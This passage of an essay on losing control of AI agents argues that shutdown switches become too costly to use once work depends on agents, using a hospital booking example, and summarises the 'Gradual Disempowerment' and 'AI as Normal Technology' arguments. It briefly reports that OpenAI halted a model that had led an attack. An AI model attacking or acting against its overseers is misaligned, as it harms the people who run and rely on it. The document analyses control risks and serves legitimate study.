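Lee's remedy seems best suited to systems that one organisation runs. OpenAI could stop its test because it owned the machines. It couldn't have stopped agents running on the computers of a thousand companies in fifty countries, even if it had known exactly what they were doing.

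### Switches that nobody can afford to use

OpenAI was also lucky that it could do without the test. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. No customers lost a service, because the model was only for internal research. The decision would have been much harder if the same agents had been paying wages or running a hospital's admissions.

Suppose a hospital has 40 clerks who each book 25 appointments a day, or 1,000 in total. It buys a system of AI agents that does the same work and keeps ten clerks for difficult cases. The hospital can still switch the agents off, but the remaining clerks can book only 250 appointments a day, so every day without the agents leaves 750 patients waiting. After a few years, there may also be nobody who remembers how to run the old system with 40 people.

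The hospital in this example can lose control of its agents without an attack or a mistake, even if it understands them completely. It has made its most reliable means of control too disruptive to use, so a manager who sees the agents doing something slightly wrong will be tempted to let them carry on.

Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore exert pressure by refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting or choosing what to buy. If AI systems take over the work, this pressure weakens, even if no AI system seeks power.

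A government that gets most of its income from taxes on wages has a strong reason to care when workers strike. If most of its income came from a few companies that ran AI systems, a strike would cost it little. Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of human influence in one area can worsen losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers might press for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies might agree.

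The argument also explains how people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Each hospital saves money by switching to agents, and one that keeps all 40 clerks has less to spend on nurses. The danger comes from the combined effect of these choices, which no single hospital decides.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread through important work slowly, over decades, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling it. They also argue that businesses will have little use for badly controlled AI because it will make too many errors. On their view, the clerks become supervisors, and the hospital keeps people who know what the agents are doing.

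This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people will hand over their work without noticing. Businesses have a reason to reject AI that makes costly mistakes, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI that makes very few. A hospital whose system books every appointment correctly still needs fewer people. Whether supervisors make up for this depends on how many there are and whether they could do the work themselves if they had to switch the agents off.

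A hospital can test how well it would manage without the agents by turning them off for one quiet Sunday and counting how many appointments its staff book. Banks, power companies and government offices could run the same test one department at a time, though nobody can run it on the whole internet. They could also pay for spare staff. The hospital, for example, could halve its daily backlog to 375 by keeping another 15 clerks, but it would be hard to keep paying them through years when nothing goes wrong.
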